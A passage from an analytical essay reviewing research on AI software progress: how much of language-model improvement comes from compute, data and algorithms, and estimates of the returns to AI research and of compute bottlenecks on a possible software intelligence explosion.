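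Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

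log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents software progress that all developers shared. It was 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first. Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, the shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

The "secret sauce" of the title is the developer effect. A group of small developers needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Efficiency also varied within a single company. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

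Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The table converts the published rates to a common scale.

| Source | Growth in training compute | Software gain | Compute's share of doublings |
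|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.1-fold a year | 2.7-fold a year | 59% |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | About 4-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 52% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5-fold a year | 2- to 6-fold a year | 47–70% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess for software) | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 41% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 5,000-fold in total | 7.5-fold in total (shared) | 81% |

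Most of the gap between Mertens and colleagues' result and the others comes from their 5,000-fold figure for growth in training compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Fivefold growth a year would give only about 25-fold in two years. Llama 2 70B is a low starting point, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a more capable model trained with far more compute. The end point may also be too high. Mertens and colleagues use a third party's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4. They acknowledge that these outside estimates are very uncertain, though compute remained the dominant factor when they excluded the estimates.

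Their estimate of software progress is much closer to other estimates. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would account for 56 per cent of the combined progress.

The 7.5-fold figure also depends too heavily on the sample to show how large software's share was at the frontier. Applying the same formula to the paper's results for ten major developers gives a shared gain of 2.2-fold, while applying it to the half of those developers' models that used the most compute gives about 50-fold.

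### How much of the software gain comes from data

In his 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho pointed out a problem with the fastest estimates of software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks scale-dependent improvements explain part of it and better training data explains much of the rest.

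The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, though their architecture and training setup are almost the same. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba used large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. He suspects that Llama 2 is better at recalling material that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

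Spending also suggests that data matters, though it shows only that companies expect data to help. Millidge put the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, at around $1 billion each. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. Millidge offered his argument as an impression from experience, without detailed evidence. His main example also doesn't hold compute fixed, since Qwen3's training set was larger as well as better. As a cleaner test, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

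Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, and Han ran a version of that test in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful pages. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on prediction error, because a model's error depends on the text it has to predict.

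At the largest size, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The split is less clear than those figures suggest. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Patel and Han measured the joint improvement separately, at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. If both single gains start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain when it comes first and 52 per cent when it comes second, so at least half in either order. Patel and Han conclude that data and recipe hardly interact, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But even if the effects add in benchmark scores, the corresponding compute gains need not multiply.

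This experiment may also favour data over algorithms for reasons that wouldn't apply to a frontier model. Poor text does more harm to small models, which have less capacity to spare. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it many times, which works less well than using a bigger, less selective collection. Many improvements in model design keep very large training runs stable or make long documents practical to process, and small experiments can't capture those benefits. The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than those trained on OpenWebText on these tests, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English.

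Choosing or rewriting text also produced large gains in other experiments. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites a roughly eightfold reduction in training text from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational web pages, and 7.7 times faster training from BeyondWeb, which systematically rephrases web documents. These gains come from separate projects with different baselines, so multiplying them would overstate the progress. Filtering is also limited by the finite supply of good pages in an existing collection. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might extend that supply.

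### Distillation and the compute that records leave out

Some gains from data come from compute that the records don't count. DistilBERT, for example, looks about 33 times more efficient than BERT, but a company with neither model would have to train both, which would use 103 per cent of BERT's compute. Distillation saves compute only when a company already has the larger "teacher" model, or trains many small models from it.

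Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. The first model to reach that score was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP, and the smallest later one was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling from it, but the figure for Minitron leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Microsoft's 61-fold advantage may also leave out such compute, because Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's secret sauce.

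Ho and colleagues note in their *Rosetta Stone* study that heavy use of synthetic data has a similar effect, because another model has to write the text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Transformer reports guesses that generating data takes around 20 per cent of companies' compute. If both figures are roughly right, a company could use more compute to produce its data than to train the final model on it. Moving compute from training to data generation would look like software progress, even if the company's total compute stayed the same.

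Distillation is probably less important for the most capable models, since they have no stronger model to learn from. Ho agrees, but thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. Smaller companies benefit more. Transformer notes that training on a larger model's outputs can multiply their compute several times, and that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this illicitly with its models.

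### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to divide up all the claimed gains, separating improvements in how models learn from improvements in data, hardware use and the range of things models can do.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Mixture-of-experts, better optimizers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its correct tuning |
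| Longer documents | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, size unknown |
| Fitting software to hardware | FlashAttention, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 3- to 20-fold on a fixed setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New training methods and uses | Reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

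A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30 per cent a year, much less than Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips and finds that communication between them reduces this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. Calling their work a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice if the compute figure already assumed that the new chips ran at 60 per cent.

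Byrnes also argues that Amodei's rate would imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, which he finds implausible. This objection is weaker because Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year was about the current rate and doesn't commit him to the same rate in every earlier year. He had cited a rate of only 1.68-fold a year from 2020 and said that progress had probably sped up since. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and invites other explanations.

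The most detailed reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, disputes Byrnes's estimates on both hardware and algorithms. Large training runs used 30 per cent of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38 and 55 per cent in the later examples it lists, so better use of chips can't have contributed anything close to a 20-fold gain. Byrnes accepted the data and revised his post. He now writes that engineers work hard to keep utilization steady as systems grow, and that the larger gains apply only to someone who keeps the same setup and improves it.

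The reply also counts more than 40 innovations in the field, compared with six in the MIT group's ablations. It lists 15 from recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models and credits one of them, the Muon optimizer, with about a twofold gain. A member of the MIT group answered that their paper covers progress only up to 2023 and that several of the later methods are important. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. Even that may be too low, because the number of operations in the GPT-2 speedrun fell roughly 30- to 40-fold in seven years, and contributors achieved nearly all of that on a fixed dataset. But they were tuning a single small model, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

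The reply's last example is Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind. Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The reply treats the difference as an algorithmic gain because none of the three used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind's tuning or unpublished methods could also explain the result. Because the older model was more efficient, the comparison shows a difference between developers, not progress over time.

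### Reasoning and other post-training gains

The published splits mostly miss reasoning, the change that did most to improve models after 2024. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. Training compute did not grow correspondingly faster. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the rate in 2024 and 2025, would make time horizons about ten times longer than the earlier, slower trend would have. It argues that companies made this progress without increasing compute costs any faster than before.

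OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to an article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Mertens and colleagues' comparison, which attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the improvement to compute, ends with GPT-4.5. Software's share would have been larger if they had ended with GPT-5, a better model that used less compute. When they added ten reasoning models to their data, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute still contributed most.

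These gains are hard to express as a multiple of training compute, even setting aside undisclosed post-training compute and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer. Researchers must estimate how much more compute the old method would have needed for the same result, and that depends on the test. Suppose reasoning training raises a score from 40 to 60 per cent. If each doubling of ordinary training compute adds 10 points on that test, the gain is worth 2 doublings, or a 4-fold increase in compute. If each doubling adds 4 points, it is worth 5 doublings, or 32-fold. If more ordinary training hardly helps, no realistic amount of compute would match the gain. Ho's review includes estimates of 5- to 30-fold for individual post-training techniques, a range that may reflect the choice of test as much as the techniques.

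A combined scale doesn't remove the problem. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the rise of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived would correspond to 8.6-fold annual growth in effective compute. The rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models would correspond to only 2.5-fold annual growth, which is less than the growth in training compute alone and would mean that software had been getting worse. More likely, the 6.5-point estimate is too high because it comes from comparing models of different dates, and models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better software.

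Post-training also makes it harder to separate algorithms from data. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs a training method, a large supply of problems or simulated environments, and a base model that already succeeds some of the time. Millidge counts the method among the few algorithmic advances with a massive impact, but says that it depends on the datasets and that it began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward. Most of the gain would disappear if any one of the three were missing, so crediting each with everything that would be lost without it would give shares that add up to far more than 100 per cent.

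## How much progress additional research effort buys

The same rate of software progress can imply a feedback loop that speeds up or one that slows down, depending on how much research produced it. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, so that a company could run three times as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the human research workforce doubled over that year, tripling the number of AI researchers would be more than enough to keep up the pace, and progress would accelerate. If the workforce grew tenfold, tripling would be far too little, and progress would slow. The returns to research, r, express this comparison as a number.

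### The Jones model

Most estimates of r use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

Ȧ/A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is software efficiency, and Ȧ/A is its growth rate. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

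The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled, and if β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

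As long as people do the research, I depends on hiring. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

Ȧ/A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and lowers it if λ is smaller. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency makes growth 15 per cent faster. With the two values swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling makes growth 13 per cent slower.

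When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. In Forethought's toy calculation, r is therefore 0.63 if the number of papers triples and 1.71 if it rises by half.

The threshold of 1 holds only if doubling A exactly doubles the AI workforce. Most estimates measure training efficiency, and doubling that might increase the workforce by more or less than a factor of two. If one doubling of measured efficiency gave one and a half doublings of research capacity, r would only have to exceed 0.67.

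### Dividing two growth rates

Researchers can rarely estimate λ and β separately, because efficiency and research effort usually rise together. They can estimate the ratio more easily. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the Jones equation must also be constant, which requires

λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

On such a steady path, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

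Tadepalli uses a growth rate for research effort of 0.86 log points a year, where a log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm. This means effort grows about 2.4-fold a year. The growth rate combines OpenAI's staff count with Epoch AI's data on headcount at AI companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year (0.74 log points), r is 0.74/0.86, or 0.86. With 3-fold growth r is 1.28, and with 10-fold growth it is 2.68.

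Published estimates of efficiency growth fall on both sides of the break-even rate of 2.4-fold a year. The central estimate in the 2024 study of language models, 2.7-fold, gives an r of 1.15, but the ends of its confidence interval give 0.68 and 2.16. Ho's 2026 best guess of 10-fold puts r far above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulations, the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether software progress would accelerate.

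Dividing growth rates gives the right value of r only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. The ratio overstates r when that growth is slowing down and understates it when it is speeding up. For example, if a project stopped hiring, its researchers would still find improvements, and dividing by zero growth in effort would make r infinite. Tadepalli also acknowledges that his growth rates cover different periods. He measures hiring mostly since late 2022, while three of his four estimates of efficiency growth cover roughly the decade from 2012. If companies hired more slowly during that decade, his ratio is too low for that period.

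### Thorstad's argument from falling research productivity

Thorstad (2024) argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, partly on the evidence that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. People catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies won more than 40 approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

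Thorstad's main example is computer chips, taken from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research achieves. For chips, this fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by greatly expanding its research. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. He adds that even a modest decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

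The evidence is good reason to think that β is above zero. But a feedback loop accelerates whenever β is below λ, so research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. The semiconductor figures imply an r of about 5. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times in the 43 years. Since the pace was steady, an 18-fold fall in productivity means that research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and r is 21 divided by 4.2. Forethought cites earlier estimates by Tom Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it warns that these may be too high.

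People did the research that improved chips, and their number did not grow in proportion to chip performance, so chips did not set off an explosion. In the scenario Thorstad disputes, AI supplies the growing workforce. The research needed for each doubling still compounds, as he points out, but so does the workforce. With λ at 1 and r at 5, each doubling takes 15 per cent more research than the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it.

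In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the Jones model, without feedback from AI, growth can accelerate with a constant workforce only if better technology makes further discoveries easier. Studies of agriculture, semiconductors and software all find that discoveries get harder instead. When AI researchers are added, better software also speeds up progress through them, and the combined effect can be strong enough for acceleration even if the first effect alone is not.

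Thorstad's argument is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that r would stay above 1 across many orders of magnitude. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but sees no particular reason for that limit to be just above human ability. Historical evidence also doesn't guarantee that r would start high. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of only 0.32, so each doubling of productivity would take more than eight times as much research as the one before.

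Erdil and colleagues found that productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 years of data behind that economy-wide estimate contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations. They could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, which is a reason to distrust the precise figure of 0.32. The same problem applies beyond economy-wide data. Any two steadily growing quantities have a ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other to grow, and that ratio estimates r only if research effort caused the progress.

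### The Stockfish estimate

The best data on this causal question come from the chess engine Stockfish, where research effort went up and down instead of rising steadily. Erdil and colleagues took 255 measurements of its playing strength and converted them into efficiency by treating about 99 rating points as a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers completed each day on Fishtest, the platform for testing proposed changes.

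Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent interval, about 0.53 to 1.12, includes the threshold of 1. Even if the central estimate is right, a loop with these exponents would slow gradually, by about 6 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. The evidence that testing influenced progress was fairly strong (p = 0.004), but people may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

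Stockfish also shows that the simple ratio of growth rates can greatly overstate r. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which would give an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The ratio is too high because, on the fitted values, Stockfish's progress was slowing over the period.

The estimate depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling of speed is worth. If it were worth 50 points instead of 99, the same improvement in play would represent about twice as many doublings of efficiency, and r would rise to about 1.65. In Hippke's experiments, extra compute helped Stockfish far less when it already had a lot, so a fixed conversion is at best an average.

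Fishtest results also measure experiments more directly than human effort, so the 0.83 figure describes what developers gain from running more tests. It provides little evidence of how much they would gain by thinking harder about which tests to run.

### Estimates for machine learning and other software

For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing in each. They started from broad assumptions that gave r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then updated them using the average rate of improvement. In computer vision, for example, this narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42.

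The intervals don't cover every source of error. For vision, Erdil and colleagues took as given the average halving time of nine months from the earlier study of image recognition, although that study's interval ran from 4 to 25 months. Dividing growth rates would give an r of about 0.5 for a halving time of 25 months and about 3.3 for one of 4 months. The estimate for satisfiability solvers has an even weaker basis. A study had concluded that software contributed at least as much as hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that solvers, like chips, had doubled in efficiency every two years.

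In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of effort. They obtained an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for vision. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, writing for Forethought the same year, estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, also based on vision. Several of these estimates rely on similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

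| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Satisfiability solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
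| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mostly cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Davidson start from Erdil and colleagues' results and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's data improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while US computer science grew by about 7 per cent a year, judging by programming jobs and degrees. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, a figure Eth and Davidson say to treat with great caution.

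They then adjust for improvements that studies of training efficiency don't measure. Post-training and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. After these adjustments, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of compute, which researchers in a software-only explosion would lack.

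These adjustments are judgements, and they could easily be off by enough to move r across the threshold. The upward adjustments add output but no research effort, which is right only if the people already counted produced those gains. They also don't carry over to newer efficiency estimates. Some of the studies that find gains of 3.5- to 10-fold a year already include part of the benefit of post-training, so doubling an r calculated from them would count that part twice.

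Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research down, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

### Which researchers, and how much compute, to count

An estimate of r depends as much on the measure of research effort as on the measure of progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer uses "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out academic research. But counting every vision paper or every academic would include much work that never helped language models.

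The choice matters because the narrower groups have grown much faster. Erdil and colleagues note that this is typical of new fields, which start with few specialists. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector have grown by about 23 per cent a year, while staff at the leading companies have more than doubled.

| Measure of research effort | Growth a year, log points | r if efficiency grows 2.1-fold | r if it grows 3-fold | r if it grows 10-fold |
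|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| Staff at leading companies | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 2.68 |
| Company staff and experiment compute | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 2.00 |

The last row of the table corrects for the omission of experiment compute, which biases r upwards. If companies made discoveries partly because they could run more experiments, counting only staff overstates how much the researchers contributed. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They weighted the two by their shares of research spending, about two thirds and one third, assuming that a company spends on each input roughly in proportion to its contribution. Combined effort then grew by 1.15 log points a year. They estimated that efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r comes to 0.96, just below the threshold.

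Freezing compute also makes the threshold harder to reach. In the simplest version of Ho and Whitfill's model, a 1 per cent rise in research labour increases total research effort by only a third of 1 per cent when experiment compute stays the same, so only a third of r contributes to the feedback loop. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1. The actual size of the reduction depends on how well additional thinking can replace additional experiments.

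Growing training runs can also distort the measure of progress. When a method's advantage increases because runs get larger, an estimate of r attributes the increase to research done in those years. Eth and Davidson describe a related problem, which is that each new scale of computing may have offered researchers new easy improvements that a fixed stock of chips would not.

Tadepalli includes one estimate that removes scale-dependent gains. The remaining progress between 2012 and 2023 was only 0.09 log points a year, which would give an r of about 0.1. This overcorrects, because a company with a large, fixed stock of chips could still have invented the Transformer and received its full benefit at that scale, although only as a one-time gain. The relevant quantity is how fast new ideas improve efficiency at one large, fixed scale, and trends in published models don't reveal it.

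The GPT-2 speedrun measures progress at a fixed but very small scale. The number of operations needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. On a steady growth path, that would give an r above 1 only if the research effort behind it grew by less than about 65 per cent a year. Nobody knows how fast that effort grew, because it includes published research by people who never entered the competition.

Staff counts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort as AI takes over more of the work. Tadepalli treats AI's past contribution to research as small enough to ignore, which is reasonable for most of the period he studies but much less so for 2026. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. If research effort is now growing faster than headcount, dividing by headcount growth will overstate r. Chan and colleagues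 want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, which would let economists measure effort directly.

### Applying the model to a much larger workforce

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the Jones model would hold in an intelligence explosion, even with perfect data. Jones built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by several orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the model.

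The equation gives implausible results at such extremes, because it implies that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast as long as λ is above zero. Ho and Whitfill argue that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't achieve unlimited progress in five minutes, because some experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This mainly affects predictions of how fast progress would be just after automation. It matters less for whether progress would accelerate in the long run, which is what r describes.

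The model also counts AI researchers without regard to their intelligence, and nobody has good data on how much a more intelligent researcher contributes compared with a larger number of ordinary ones. Ho and Whitfill think accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would raise r. But if the output of research is intelligence rather than efficiency, that output may have grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

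They conclude that further statistical work on existing data has little left to offer, and they propose three kinds of experiment:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much of software progress comes from data. A large share would make them think an explosion less likely. Patel and Han's 2026 experiment was a small version of this.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Random assignment would separate the effect of compute from the effect of talent, which company records can't do because the best-funded teams also tend to attract the best people.
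- Test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with much less experiment compute.

The second experiment comes closest to measuring the quantity the feedback loop depends on, since it varies compute while keeping the researchers' average ability the same. The third is the hardest to carry out at frontier scale, because testing an improvement there requires a training run that only a few companies can afford.

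## Whether software can advance while compute stands still

With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might have too little compute to test their ideas, or they might find ideas that help only in training runs larger than their company can carry out. More labour could ease the first problem, because researchers can plan tests more carefully or run them at a smaller scale, but it can't make the largest possible training run any larger.

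### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists often model two partly interchangeable inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, and labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2 times its old level. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At an elasticity of 2, it rises by a factor of about 266.

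| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, equal weights | 1,000 times the labour, two thirds of the weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | 10 |
| 2 | 266 | No limit | 126 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and with compute fixed, adding labour cannot raise output past a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs weighted equally, ten times the labour multiplies output by about 1.8, and no amount of labour can more than double it. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

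The last column shows that the weights matter too. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the weight on compute equals compute's current share of that spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds for OpenAI. The equal weights usually used in this debate therefore probably overstate what extra labour can do.

The elasticity also determines how high the returns to research, r, must be for software progress to keep accelerating. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r times the weight on labour has to exceed 1, so with a weight of one third, r has to exceed 3. If it is below 1, research output eventually levels off at a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. These conditions describe the long run, and with an elasticity of 0.83, research could still speed up tenfold or more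 before it came close to the ceiling.

Most estimates of the elasticity come from other industries. Tom Davidson reviews them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and finds that, with equal weights, they imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times the current pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used one of these estimates, 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

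### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI research itself. They reasoned that a company wanting to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will buy more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The strength of this response reveals the elasticity:

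ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices leads to 2 per cent more compute per employee.

Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of research spending rose. That share would have fallen if labour and compute were complements, so this version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

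Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of those runs, T, which changes the equation to

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T

Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so experiments at that scale became more expensive relative to staff. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as we would expect if researchers couldn't work without them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

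| Data used | Elasticity between labour and compute | Elasticity between labour and frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
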